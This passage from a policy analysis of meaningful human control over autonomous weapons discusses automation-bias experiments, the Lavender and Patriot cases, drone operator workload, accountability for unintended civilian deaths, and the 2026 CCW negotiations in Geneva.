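Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the original sample who were of similar age and had attended university. To measure errors, they used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture:

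| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of the same rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The third row is the most useful for judging human control. It suggests that even the cadets would let through about one wrong recommendation in twelve, in a task where they could see the evidence for themselves. The last row probably overstates how often people distrusted good advice. Judging by the number of rounds, it seems to include cases where the participant's first answer was already right, so there was no reason to switch.

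The cadets also switched more often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it had not (4.6%), while the comparison group hardly distinguished between the two. Commanders should want roughly this attitude, and the result gives some support to the idea that training helps. But the experiment cannot isolate the effect of training, because the cadets were better at the task to begin with and took part three years after the public did. There were also no lives at stake.

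Real targeting software should also be right far more often than the advisers in these experiments, which were wrong about half the time. That could make its errors harder to catch, because a supervisor who sees one error in a thousand recommendations gets little practice at spotting them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when the automation is consistently accurate.

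People can also make the opposite mistake and reject a system's correct output. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output. A human veto would not have helped, because the crew was wrong.

On this evidence, people catch many errors when they have time and independent information to check the machine against. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute and almost no information from any source other than the machine.

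### Lavender and the 20 seconds

The dispute over Lavender, the Israeli system that proposed people as targets in Gaza, is about how much Israeli personnel checked its recommendations. According to The Cove, they reportedly approved recommendations after about 20 seconds and treated them as equivalent to human analysis. The Israeli military rejects that account.

Citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, Kahn and colleagues also consider the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike probably wrong. They think the way Israel used Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, the decisive human judgement was the choice of that level, and an operator who approved targets quickly was applying a policy someone else had set. That would move responsibility up the chain of command, but it wouldn't show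 that the policy was good.

The length of the final approval doesn't show whether the review caught mistakes. Twenty seconds could be enough if analysts had already spent a day checking the file, but five minutes would be useless if the officer looked only at Lavender's own output. How often reviewers rejected recommendations would be more informative. If 10% of the recommendations were wrong and reviewers rejected only 1% of all recommendations, at least 90% of the errors would have got through, however long each review took.

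The scale matters even if the lower figures are correct. The Cove considers a target list of 37,000 or 3,700 people and an error rate of 10% or 1%, so between 37 and 3,700 people could be wrongly listed.

Longer reviews need not take much staff time. Spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names takes about 206 hours, and spending 200 seconds takes about 2,060. Twenty officers working 50 hours a week could do the longer review in about two weeks. A short review is easier to excuse when a target is about to disappear, but the decision to put a person on a list seldom has to be so quick.

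As long as the figures are contested, Lavender cannot be used to measure automation bias. The case does show why a force that relies on human approval should record what reviewers checked and rejected. Without those records, neither the military nor its critics can demonstrate whether the approval made a difference.

### When there is no time to ask

The case against requiring a person's approval is strongest in missile defence. According to Bode, designers began automating air defences in the 1960s because low-flying anti-ship missiles were too fast for existing systems and their crews. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* also points out that computers are well suited to calculating an interception. Even Hawley, who warned the Army against relying on Patriot's automatic mode, accepts that ballistic missiles leave too little time for a person to take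 part directly in each step.

The campaign in which three airmen were killed also showed what automation could achieve. Patriot crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the US Air Force required Patriot units to get its approval for each engagement, even in self-defence. There was often too little time to get it, and Hawley thought the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot protected, so it is unknown how many people the delay might have killed.

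A massed attack makes the problem worse. An operator who needs ten seconds to assess each incoming drone can assess six in a minute. If 20 arrive in that minute, she must leave 14 alone, approve firing on them without assessing them, or switch to automatic mode. More operators would help only if they had separate screens and could agree quickly on who was handling which drone.

But several of the measures that might have saved the Tornado would not have slowed the Patriot crew that shot it down. The RAF board wanted the computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile to be much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. It also found that planners had ignored the Patriot batteries when they chose the aircraft's route. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. People would do this work before an attack, so the crew could still respond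 within seconds. Safety and speed do trade off, but in 2003 the Army was far from the point where improving one required sacrificing the other.

### Jamming, Spiderweb and the V2U

Operators of offensive drones may have plenty of time to think but no way to communicate with the aircraft. If the enemy jams the radio, a drone that must wait for approval cannot attack when it reaches the target.

In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's 2025 raid on Russian airfields, operators chose the target groups while they still had a link to the drones, and the drones' software could finish the attack without it.

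According to Just Security, the sensors and software on Russia's V2U drone let it operate where jamming blocks radio control, and it can reportedly find, select and attack a target with no operator involved. A force with such a weapon does not need to see the target before the radio link fails, or to have a link at all.

The Spiderweb method sacrifices relatively little effectiveness when the target is a parked bomber. It is much less useful against a mobile air-defence launcher that nobody has found yet, and requiring approval of each target would be a real disadvantage in that mission. The size of the disadvantage depends on how well weapons that select their own targets work. Ukrainian intelligence has described what the V2U can do, but a commander deciding whether to copy it would also need to know how often it attacks the right object, finds nothing, or hits a civilian vehicle.

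Armed forces have also been gaining speed without giving up human approval. In the 2026 war against Iran, CENTCOM reportedly made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, an AI decision-support system, to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Earlier, an American corps used Maven and 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Kahn and colleagues, who report both examples, consider such software an important reason the United States could strike thousands of Iranian targets so quickly.

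A country can speed up its attacks considerably and still have people select the targets. But the software may produce recommendations faster than anyone can examine them, which would make human approval a formality.

### How many drones can one person control?

Anduril advertises teams of cheap drones commanded by a single operator, which would appeal to a country that can build drones faster than it can train crews. But Anduril's Altius drones have reportedly needed the operator to decide on each target, which limits how many one person can use.

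Suppose each drone finds a possible target every ten minutes and the operator needs one minute to assess it. Eight drones would keep her busy eight minutes out of every ten, and some would have to wait because their requests would sometimes overlap. With 12, she would fall further behind the longer the mission lasted. If she hurried, she would be more likely to accept whatever the software proposed.

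The operator has less drastic options than letting all 12 drones choose for themselves. She could approve a group of vehicles with one decision, as Ukraine's operators did at the airfields. She could let the drones attack radars on an uninhabited ridge within preset limits, and make the decisions near a village herself. Or she could fly fewer drones. Each option gives up some firepower, and the loss would matter most to a force short of operators.

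### Would an opponent without these limits win?

A military that doesn't need a person to approve every strike can attack faster, keep fighting when the radio fails and use more drones per soldier than one that does. On this argument, a country that adopts meaningful human control puts itself at a disadvantage, because its enemy will not follow the same rule.

The argument is persuasive against a rule that requires live human approval of every target in every situation, but much weaker against control through limits on use. A munition's software can store its permitted target types, area and flight time, so those limits still apply when the radio is jammed. An air-defence crew can set a narrow target description before the attack, and the system can still respond at machine speed.

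A munition that these limits confine to a small area will miss a launcher just outside it, while an unrestricted enemy weapon may keep searching and find its target. Preset limits may also fail to protect a bus that stops beside the target after launch. A commander who relies on them accepts some extra danger to civilians, some loss of military effect, or both.

People who argue from competition also tend to assume that autonomous weapons help the side that frees them from human control. Patriot's mistakes destroyed two coalition aircraft and killed three airmen. The coalition then lost the use of the system because its own commanders no longer trusted it. An army whose drones attack its own vehicles may have to impose tighter controls in the middle of a war than it would have chosen beforehand.

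The more cautious side might not always win. Against a large missile attack, a force that required a person to approve each shot could lose a ship in minutes. In a long campaign among civilians and friendly troops, avoiding mistakes might matter more than saving a few seconds on each strike. It makes sense to judge a limit for a particular mission by comparing the targets it would cause a force to miss with the mistakes it would prevent.

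### Do autonomous weapons make fewer mistakes than people?

If autonomous weapons made fewer mistakes than soldiers and pilots, requiring more human involvement could kill more people. People make enough mistakes in combat to take this possibility seriously. Slayton's *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (2026) reported that CENTCOM's preliminary assessment attributed the loss of the jet on 4 December 2026 to another American aircraft. In December 2024, the US Navy shot down one of its own F/A-18s over the Red Sea. In March 2026, friendly fire brought down three American F-15Es, and *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cited people who believed that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible.

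These incidents do not show that a machine would have done better. CENTCOM had not finished investigating the F-16 shootdown, and did not explain in its first statement what part, if any, automated identification played. A pilot who fires at the wrong aircraft may have acted on a computer's incorrect identification or ignored a correct one.

Counting mistakes without counting the opportunities to make them is also misleading. Two of the 11 American Patriot engagements in 2003 hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18%, which the Army rightly found unacceptable. Two losses in 41,000 coalition flights is a rate of about one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would make the rate per observation far lower. Although all three rates describe the same two mistakes, someone could make Patriot look remarkably safe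 by comparing the lowest one with the share of human pilots' shots that hit friendly forces.

A fair test would compare people, autonomous weapons and people assisted by AI in the same encounters, with the same sensors and time limits. It would include civilians, friendly forces and an enemy who tries to deceive them. Independent investigators would establish what each object was and count both wrongful attacks and missed targets, because a weapon that never fires would make no wrongful attacks but miss every target. They would also need to record when someone correctly held fire.

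A test comparing the error rates of people and an autonomous weapon would have to be large. Suppose people wrongly attack 2% of the civilian vehicles they encounter, and the weapon wrongly attacks 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 2,300 independent encounters for the people and another 2,300 for the weapon. If the rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, they would need about 47,000 for each.

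Neither the Patriot inquiries nor the aircraft-identification experiments offer such a comparison. The inquiries had no human-only defence to compare with Patriot. In the experiments, the researchers decided when the AI would be wrong, so the results show how people respond to its errors but not how often a real weapon makes them. Armed forces may have better data in test records and combat logs, but they do not always publish it. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot, for example, is classified.

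A good result would still apply only to the mission tested. Evidence that a gun distinguishes incoming missiles from aircraft better than a sailor does would not show that it can recognise a soldier trying to surrender, or judge whether destroying a radar is worth the danger to people nearby. Good data on the gun could justify less human involvement in each shot. The officer with the munition near the town could rely on the claim that it makes fewer mistakes than she would only if the data covered civilian radars, decoys and people who arrive after launch.

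## Would the standard add anything to existing law and accountability?

Better data on mistakes would help a commander decide when to rely on a weapon but would not settle whether the law already requires human control. The United States and Russia hold that the existing rules are enough. The ICRC thinks those rules already depend on human judgement, so a standard would mostly explain what obeying them requires. Mexico, Austria and many other states want new rules because they think weapons that choose their own targets raise problems the existing rules do not resolve.

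### Do the existing rules already cover these weapons?

The United States argues that the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions bind states and people, so the person who launches a munition, not the munition itself, must determine whether a radar is a military objective. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, it added that armed forces have used weapons that select targets, such as Aegis and Patriot, for decades "without legal controversy". It thinks the law may even encourage the use of such weapons where they put fewer civilians at risk than the alternatives.

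The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the Geneva talks, objects to the word "control". Weapons treaties aim to protect civilians, and control is only one way to do that. Taking control away from a person can even serve that person's intentions. For instance, a US Air Force system takes over an aircraft that is about to fly into the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

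The war in Ukraine supports part of this argument. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) describes Russian drones that operators steer through a fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot disrupt. The operators can abort an attack at any time, yet Russian forces have used these drones to hunt civilians. Short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, a total 120% higher than in 2024. Full control over a weapon doesn't make its use lawful. But supporters of the standard claim only that control is necessary, and these attacks don't refute that.

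Russia accepts human control and mainly objects to an international test of whether its control is good enough. The Russian Federation's *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) calls meaningful human control "generally not relevant to the law", but commits Russia to keeping human control over autonomous weapons, provided that each state chooses the method. It also accepts that limits on targets, duration and area could help forces comply with the law.

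Opponents can fairly object that nobody knows whether the standard would add nothing or restrict legitimate weapons, because states interpret "meaningful human control" differently. Opponents sometimes argue that it would do both, which is impossible for one rule. The differing interpretations are a reason to define the phrase, and the United States has already tried to define something similar. With six other states, including Britain and Australia, it proposed draft articles under which anyone relying on a weapon's autonomous functions must do so in good faith and with due diligence. Whether that reliance is lawful may depend on how well the function should perform, what alternatives exist and how urgent the situation is.

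Under that test, the officer with the radar-hunting munition should not launch if nobody has tried it near towns, she has another weapon that she can aim at one radar, and the attack can wait. The draft articles give her more help than the general rules they interpret, which suggests that those rules need more explanation, even if nothing needs to be added to them.

### Does the law already require human judgement?

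The ICRC reasons from the same starting point as the United States. States and armed groups are abstract entities, so people have to apply the law for them. Decisions about how to apply it depend on circumstances that no formula fully captures, so a person has to make them. She can do that only if she can anticipate, direct and limit the weapon's effects.

During the 2026 Geneva talks, the ICRC told delegates that this control over effects comes from existing law and is not a new rule. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, also records the ICRC agreeing that the law does not necessarily require direct control of the weapon itself.

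The ICRC position paper gives examples of judgements that are hard to reduce to a formula. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to help the enemy is taking a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers may attack him while he does it. If he steals them for personal gain, he keeps his protection from attack, yet a sensor would detect the same movements in both cases. Surrender is just as difficult to judge, because a soldier who lays down a rifle and raises his hands may look to a sensor like one who is about to shoulder it. Even a white flag has no agreed meaning, since Belgium and France treat it as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as an offer to negotiate.

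Using an anti-personnel weapon that missed such signs could break another old rule, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC thinks this would be especially likely with a swarm.

These examples matter less for a munition that targets radars, but the ICRC also considers a weapon indiscriminate by nature, and its use equivalent to firing blind, if its users cannot understand, predict or explain what it does. A radar-targeting munition whose software kept learning after launch might therefore be unlawful even far from any town. In comments on the draft text for the Geneva talks, the ICRC (2026) argued that requiring weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable would put the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice.

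Britain and Australia take a position between the ICRC's and Washington's. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* (Varella, 2025) records a debate in which both accepted the US view that human control is not a separate legal requirement. But Britain called control essential for complying with the law, and Australia called it a means of doing so. Austria pointed to the duty to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful, which is hard to fulfil without some control. That duty covers only what is feasible, so a commander might say she could not recall a munition that had no radio link. In the ICRC's view, though, the law may have required her to choose another weapon.

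In practice, the ICRC and the United States both expect the commander to make her legal judgement before launch, but they differ on how much uncertainty she may accept. The ICRC wants her to be able to judge every possible strike, whereas the United States proposes judging her on whether she relied on the weapon honestly and carefully.

Some of the ICRC's recommendations go beyond existing law as the ICRC reads it. The law permits an attack that may kill civilians if the expected harm is not excessive, so confining autonomous weapons to places without civilians would be a stricter rule. The ICRC acknowledges that existing law "does not hold all the answers". WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reports that in March 2026 the ICRC told delegates their text should clarify existing rules and add specific measures, as well as restate the law.

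### What can only a new rule settle?

The history of landmines suggests that general rules do not make specific ones unnecessary. The rule of distinction already applied to mines when states adopted special restrictions on them in 1980. States tightened those restrictions in 1996, and a year later most of them banned anti-personnel mines altogether. States also banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before anyone had fielded them. They did not wait in either case for proof that every possible use was unlawful.

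Existing law leaves open at least two important choices about autonomous weapons. One is how great a risk of mistaken attacks a commander may accept. In the earlier example of a small search area, the chance of hitting at least one civilian vehicle was 6%, and no treaty specifies whether that is too high. Another is whether a weapon may select human beings at all. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch complained that much of the draft text merely repeats existing law, and asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

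The phrase "meaningful human control" would not settle either matter. A state that accepted it would still have to decide about the 6%. In the debate Varella recorded, the campaign group Article 36 called the phrase an "overarching shorthand" that needs more specific obligations to give it substance. The case for new law therefore depends mostly on those obligations.

### If nobody meant to kill civilians, who answers?

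Many supporters of the standard worry more about accountability than about the wording of the rules. Suppose the officer launches her munition with proper approval, a current estimate of nearby civilians and good test results from similar towns. The munition mistakes a weather radar beside a clinic for a military one and kills five people. Nobody intended this, and testing had shown no sign of the problem.

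A criminal court would probably acquit her, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to direct an attack at civilians intentionally, or to launch one knowing that it will cause them clearly excessive harm, and she did neither. The programmers, testers and lawyers would be even harder to convict, since each played a limited part and could say that nobody can test for every situation.

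Command responsibility would not help much either, because no subordinate committed a crime and a munition cannot commit one.

That leaves the state, which is responsible for what its armed forces do even if nobody proves that a particular soldier had a guilty mind. But the state's conduct must still breach international law, and the deaths may not be a breach if the officer took all feasible precautions and the expected harm was not excessive. The state could compensate the families voluntarily without admitting any wrong.

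The United States denies that this is an accountability gap, arguing that people remain responsible for their decisions whatever weapon they use. That is true in the sense that the officer must explain why she launched. But if her explanation is good, nobody is liable for the deaths.

The same thing can happen with ordinary weapons. American investigators found no negligence even though a Patriot crew had approved the shot that brought down the Tornado. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. Human control does not guarantee that anyone is to blame, and a state can be held responsible for a breach even without such control.

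But autonomy probably makes such cases more common. Investigators can ask a person who picked a target what she saw and why she fired, but if a munition picked it, they can ask only whether the launch was reasonable in general, which a careful officer can more easily justify. Automatic logs could help, as the United States points out, by showing what the weapon detected. That would explain the mistake, but it might not show that anyone was at fault.

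Some lawyers propose that a state should pay for all harm its autonomous weapons cause to civilians, even when no one is at fault. The families at the clinic could then claim compensation. Critics reply that compensation cannot replace criminal punishment, because a criminal court condemns the act and punishes the person who committed it.

### Does command responsibility close the gap?

Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, proposes a definition of meaningful human control that would deal with part of the problem. Miller, a US Army lawyer, defines it as the control a commander needs in order to exercise responsible command. Designers would have to ensure that commanders can:

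1. understand what the weapon can and cannot do, and pass this on to their forces;
2. limit at least the time and area in which it operates;
3. investigate effectively why it did something unexpected.

The control required would vary with the weapon and the place. Miller imagines a weapon that hunts tanks and mistakes other objects for them slightly more often than a person would. Its commander could restrict it to stretches of road far from towns, use it when traffic is light, and set up roadblocks to keep civilians out. She could save her helicopters for the towns, because their pilots are better at telling enemies from civilians. If she wanted to use the weapon closer to towns, she might need no-fire areas or a human supervisor. If she still could not rely on it there, she would need more direct control.

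Miller accepts that nobody may be criminally liable for a truly unforeseeable mistake, which he compares to a satellite-guided bomb going astray because of an unexpected fault. But the commander must then find out what happened and try to prevent it from happening again. If she fails to investigate and the weapon kills again, she can no longer call the mistake unforeseeable. The investigation needs technical expertise, so a higher headquarters would probably carry it out.

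Applied to the clinic, this approach gives different answers depending on what the investigators find:

| Finding | Who would probably answer |
|---|---|
| Nobody could have foreseen the mistake | No individual; the state only if it broke a rule |
| Headquarters knew of the fault but told nobody | The senior commander, for failing to prepare subordinates |
| The officer knew, or should have known, and launched anyway | The officer |
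| The same fault had killed before and nobody investigated | The commanders who kept using the weapon |

This narrows the accountability gap considerably, but mostly by making commanders answer for their preparations before the attack and their investigation afterwards. They don't answer for the attack itself, so the families of the first five victims still have nobody to hold responsible.

Miller says that a weapon can surprise its commander in this way only once, but software that changes every week and can fail in many ways could do so repeatedly. If a munition has ten separate faults that appear only in combat, each could cause a first accident. Investigators would also have to decide whether a mistake involving a weather radar gave fair warning of one involving an airport radar.

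His solution works only if investigators can explain the weapon's behaviour. If they cannot find out why it attacked the clinic, he expects commanders either to restrict it severely or to stop using it. A court might also refuse to accept a weapon's malfunction as a substitute for a subordinate's crime. It could still punish a commander for her own unlawful decisions without relying on the doctrine.

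### Is the phrase too vague to be a rule?

The vagueness of "meaningful human control" helped the term spread, but it is a weakness in a legal duty. Miller cites Rebecca Crootof's 2015 article *A Meaningful Floor for Meaningful Human Control* to show that an ambiguous term can help diplomats agree, but he thinks such a term has little value when someone has to apply it. One state could decide that careful planning is enough, while another could insist on direct human control of every action. South Korea asked for a footnote or a one-page explanation if the related phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" stayed in the draft text.

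Even the order of the words has been a problem. In the 2026 talks, Israel welcomed a change from "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment" because the older version might suggest that people must control the weapon continuously.

One reply is that the law of war already depends on vague words. No treaty specifies how many civilian deaths are "excessive", or how careful a "reasonable" commander must be. Armed forces have worked out what these words mean in practice through manuals, training, legal advice and investigations of particular attacks. In 1980, states defined "feasible" precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, and officers work with this definition even though it is imprecise.

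That process is slow and doesn't always succeed. States still disagree about whether to weigh civilian harm against the military advantage of a single strike or of the whole attack it belongs to. Practice with autonomous weapons is partly secret, and Bode's work on air defence suggests that such practice can lower a standard as easily as clarify it. A vague phrase may be enough to guide government policy, but it would be a poor basis for imprisoning an officer.

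"Appropriate levels of human judgment" is no more precise, and informed readers disagree about what it requires. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) interprets it to mean that commanders and operators must be able to override a weapon when necessary, but Directive 3000.09 contains no such general rule.

The American distinction between judgement and control is useful, but it weakens the standard less than the United States suggests. The 2018 working paper describes an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but approves its recommendations by reflex, and argues that she exercises little judgement despite her "meaningful control". Supporters of the standard would deny that her control is meaningful, and their own example of the light bulb and the button makes almost the same point.

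In March 2026, the American delegation proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. An officer who only pretended to consider the risks would fail the good faith requirement, but one who considered them honestly but badly could still meet it. The due-diligence factors in the draft articles are more useful than any of these phrases, because investigators can ask for evidence about each one.

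### Does killing by machine violate human dignity?

Some opponents of autonomous weapons would object even if the weapons never made a mistake. Their argument applies even to enemy soldiers, whom the law usually permits others to kill. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, drawing on Thomas Nagel, argues that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person, including when we decide to kill him. A soldier taking aim can recognise her target as someone like herself. She may spare him even when the law does not require it, and if she fires, she has to live with her choice. When an autonomous weapon matches him to a target profile, nobody has decided that this particular man should die. On this view, killing him this way wrongs him, however accurate the weapon is.

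The most serious objection is that war has long involved killing without such recognition. An artillery crew may never know whom its shells hit, so if dignity requires somebody to consider each victim, artillery violates it too. If dignity requires only that someone decide to attack the soldiers in a certain place, a commander who activates an autonomous weapon may meet that requirement. Another philosopher, Susanne Burri, sees no more disrespect in a machine following its program than in a lion hunting. The United States argues that using a technology that protects civilians is likely to be more ethical than refusing it. A family might also care more about surviving than about who or what made the decision.

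A defender of the standard could answer that an artillery crew chooses a place and accepts that anyone there may die, whereas an anti-personnel autonomous weapon examines individuals and selects some of them. This difference is real, and it explains why many people find such weapons especially disturbing. But it supports a ban on weapons that select people much better than it supports a general standard of control. It has little bearing on a munition that selects radars, even though that munition may kill the soldiers who operate them.

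It also sets demanding requirements for human approval, because an officer who accepts a name from a computer after 20 seconds has hardly recognised the person named.

### What would the standard add before an attack?

Even if the existing rules covered every attack, they would regulate much of the preparation for an attack only indirectly. A commander must take feasible precautions, but what is feasible depends on the weapon she has been given. Article 36 reviews happen before the attack, but they don't have to determine whether a tired operator can understand the weapon's display.

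A standard of control could place duties directly on the state. For example, under the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the draft under discussion in Geneva, states should repeat the legal review after changes that significantly affect how a weapon selects targets, and should ensure context-appropriate human judgement and control throughout the weapon's life. Miller's definition would add a duty to design weapons so that commanders can limit the time and area of their use and investigators can reconstruct a failure.

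The United States accepts much of this in substance. Its draft articles say that states should provide understandable controls, guidance on proper use, training in the weapon's limitations, and suitable rules of engagement. The standard would add little for a country that already does these things, though it might make the duties harder for a later government to drop. It would require considerably more change from a country with no comparable policy.

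Such duties would also help in the clinic case. If the munition kept no record of what it had detected, or nobody had taught the officer how it fails, the state would have breached an obligation regardless of intent. The families could point to that breach without proving a war crime. An inspector who read the training file and test reports might have found the breach months before the launch.

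## Where do states stand, and what could a country support internationally?

When the parties to the CCW held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, most wanted to begin negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons, which could include duties like these. Instead they agreed that the Group of Governmental Experts will spend 2027 and 2028 trying to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. According to Jurist, a legal news service, states will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

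Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the result as a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Thöni has a point, because the group can now draft an instrument, whereas its previous mandate covered only the "elements" of one. But no state has promised to accept any legal obligation at the end of the process.

### How did the consensus rule shape the result?

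The CCW has 128 parties, and any of them can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposed mandate shrank during the week. His newsletter favours a treaty, but the sequence of texts is informative whatever one thinks of the outcome:

| When | Proposal under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
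| Thursday evening | The same proposal, with its main terms in square brackets to mark them as disputed |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force left open |
| By 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

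Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" until the end. The majority probably kept making concessions because the experts' mandate was about to expire, and the group could not continue without a new one.

The verb may matter less than the night's bargaining over it suggests. In 2019 the UN General Assembly adopted a Russian proposal to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and that process produced a treaty. More importantly, the Geneva mandate does not commit to making the instrument binding. The experts must also work by consensus, so Russia and the United States can repeat their objections in 2028, and any other party can object too.

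Liu (2025) warned in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* that treaty negotiations might not begin until after 2026, the UN Secretary-General's target year for concluding one. The CCW adopted its most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, in 2003.

### Which weapons does the experts' text cover?

The group will likely start from the set of elements it adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, had circulated a "rolling text" and revised it as the talks went on. The UN disarmament office, UNODA, lists a draft from December 2025, another from June 2026 and two versions of the draft report before the final one.

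EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) examines the definition that states adopted. The definition covers one or more weapons and other components "operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target, causing loss of life, without an operator stepping in. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, In den Bosch told delegates that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A weapon with an autonomous mode would therefore presumably count even while its crew chose every target. The American directive, by contrast, classifies a weapon mainly by the operator's role.

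The chair also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which the text apparently uses to exclude some attacks from the definition. The people planning the attack must have identified the group themselves, for example as a particular formation. If they choose only a category and let the system find objects within it, the system is still autonomous. This closely matches the American distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, so it is equally unclear how it applies when a formation of tanks scatters.

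Earlier drafts of the definition covered only "functionally integrated" components. EJIL: Talk! argues that this excluded equipment loosely connected to a weapon, such as a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery that can fire without it. Under the adopted wording, any sensor or program in a network might count as part of an autonomous weapon because it could contribute to an attack, and might then need a legal weapons review. The chair said the new phrase meant the same as the old one. If he is wrong, the definition, like the broader proposal from CSIS, would make it hard to distinguish the weapon from headquarters software.

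### What would the text forbid and require?

The draft of 18 December 2025 from the CCW GGE on LAWS sets out both prohibitions and measures for users. It would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons that:

- cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or cannot otherwise comply with humanitarian law;
- have effects in an attack that nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires.

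It would also forbid using them to attack civilians or civilian objects. It would bar states from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law, but would let them keep the minimum number needed for training and for developing countermeasures.

All this is close to existing law. The rule on effects would be most useful to a commander, because it applies to the circumstances of a particular attack. The officer near the town could not satisfy it by showing that her munition had performed well over a desert.

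The draft also contains five measures through which states "should" ensure human judgement and control:

1. Use the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethics.
2. Make sure that those responsible can anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting target types, duration, area and the number of attacks.
3. Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, for instance through machine learning during the mission.
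4. Make sure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
5. Confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

The second measure lists the limits of use that a careful commander would already set, but gives no figures. Whether a person must be able to stop an attack is disputed, and the fourth measure does not require it. A munition with a self-destruct timer and no radio link could comply, so the officer could launch a weapon she could not recall. Sharkey would call that a loss of meaningful control, while the Dutch advisers of 2015 would probably have accepted it.

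The fifth measure would steer these weapons away from soldiers as well as civilians, because soldiers are not military objects. If binding, it would be a major restriction.

Other provisions cover realistic testing, training, understandable controls and steps to reduce automation bias. States "must" also have effective ways to investigate incidents that may involve violations of humanitarian law. The draft does not specify what records a weapon has to keep, though investigators would depend on them.

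### How did the wording on human control change?

The phrase "meaningful human control" never became the agreed wording. The drafts used a longer formula, which states weakened in several steps:

| Stage | Wording on human control | Who pressed for what |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | A duty to ensure "context-appropriate human control and judgement", with a matching prohibition | Article 36 wanted to keep both |
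| December 2025 | Such judgement and control "is needed" for compliance; states "should" take measures; no separate prohibition | The United States, Britain and Australia had denied that control is a separate legal requirement |
| During 2026 | "Control and human judgment" | Israel welcomed the new order; the United States had proposed "good faith human judgement and care" |
| September 2026 | "Control and human judgment" stays, but without human review of targets that AI selects | The United States and Russia pressed for the deletion |

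Article 36 (2025) thought the combination of a duty and a prohibition had wide support. By December the text no longer contained the prohibition. Reaching Critical Will, WILPF's disarmament programme, reported that the chair had also moved the control wording from the section on existing law to the one on rules for autonomous weapons. The move suited states that see control as a means of obeying the law, but it made the text less useful for arguing that the law already requires human control.

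The largest known cuts came on the last day in September. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reported, citing an investigation by The Washington Post, that the United States and Russia forced out a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. Tan (2026), in Xinhua's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, gives more of the Post's findings. The text also lost requirements that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and that their users take ethics into account. The UN had switched off its cameras, and civil society observers had left. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to follow the changes.

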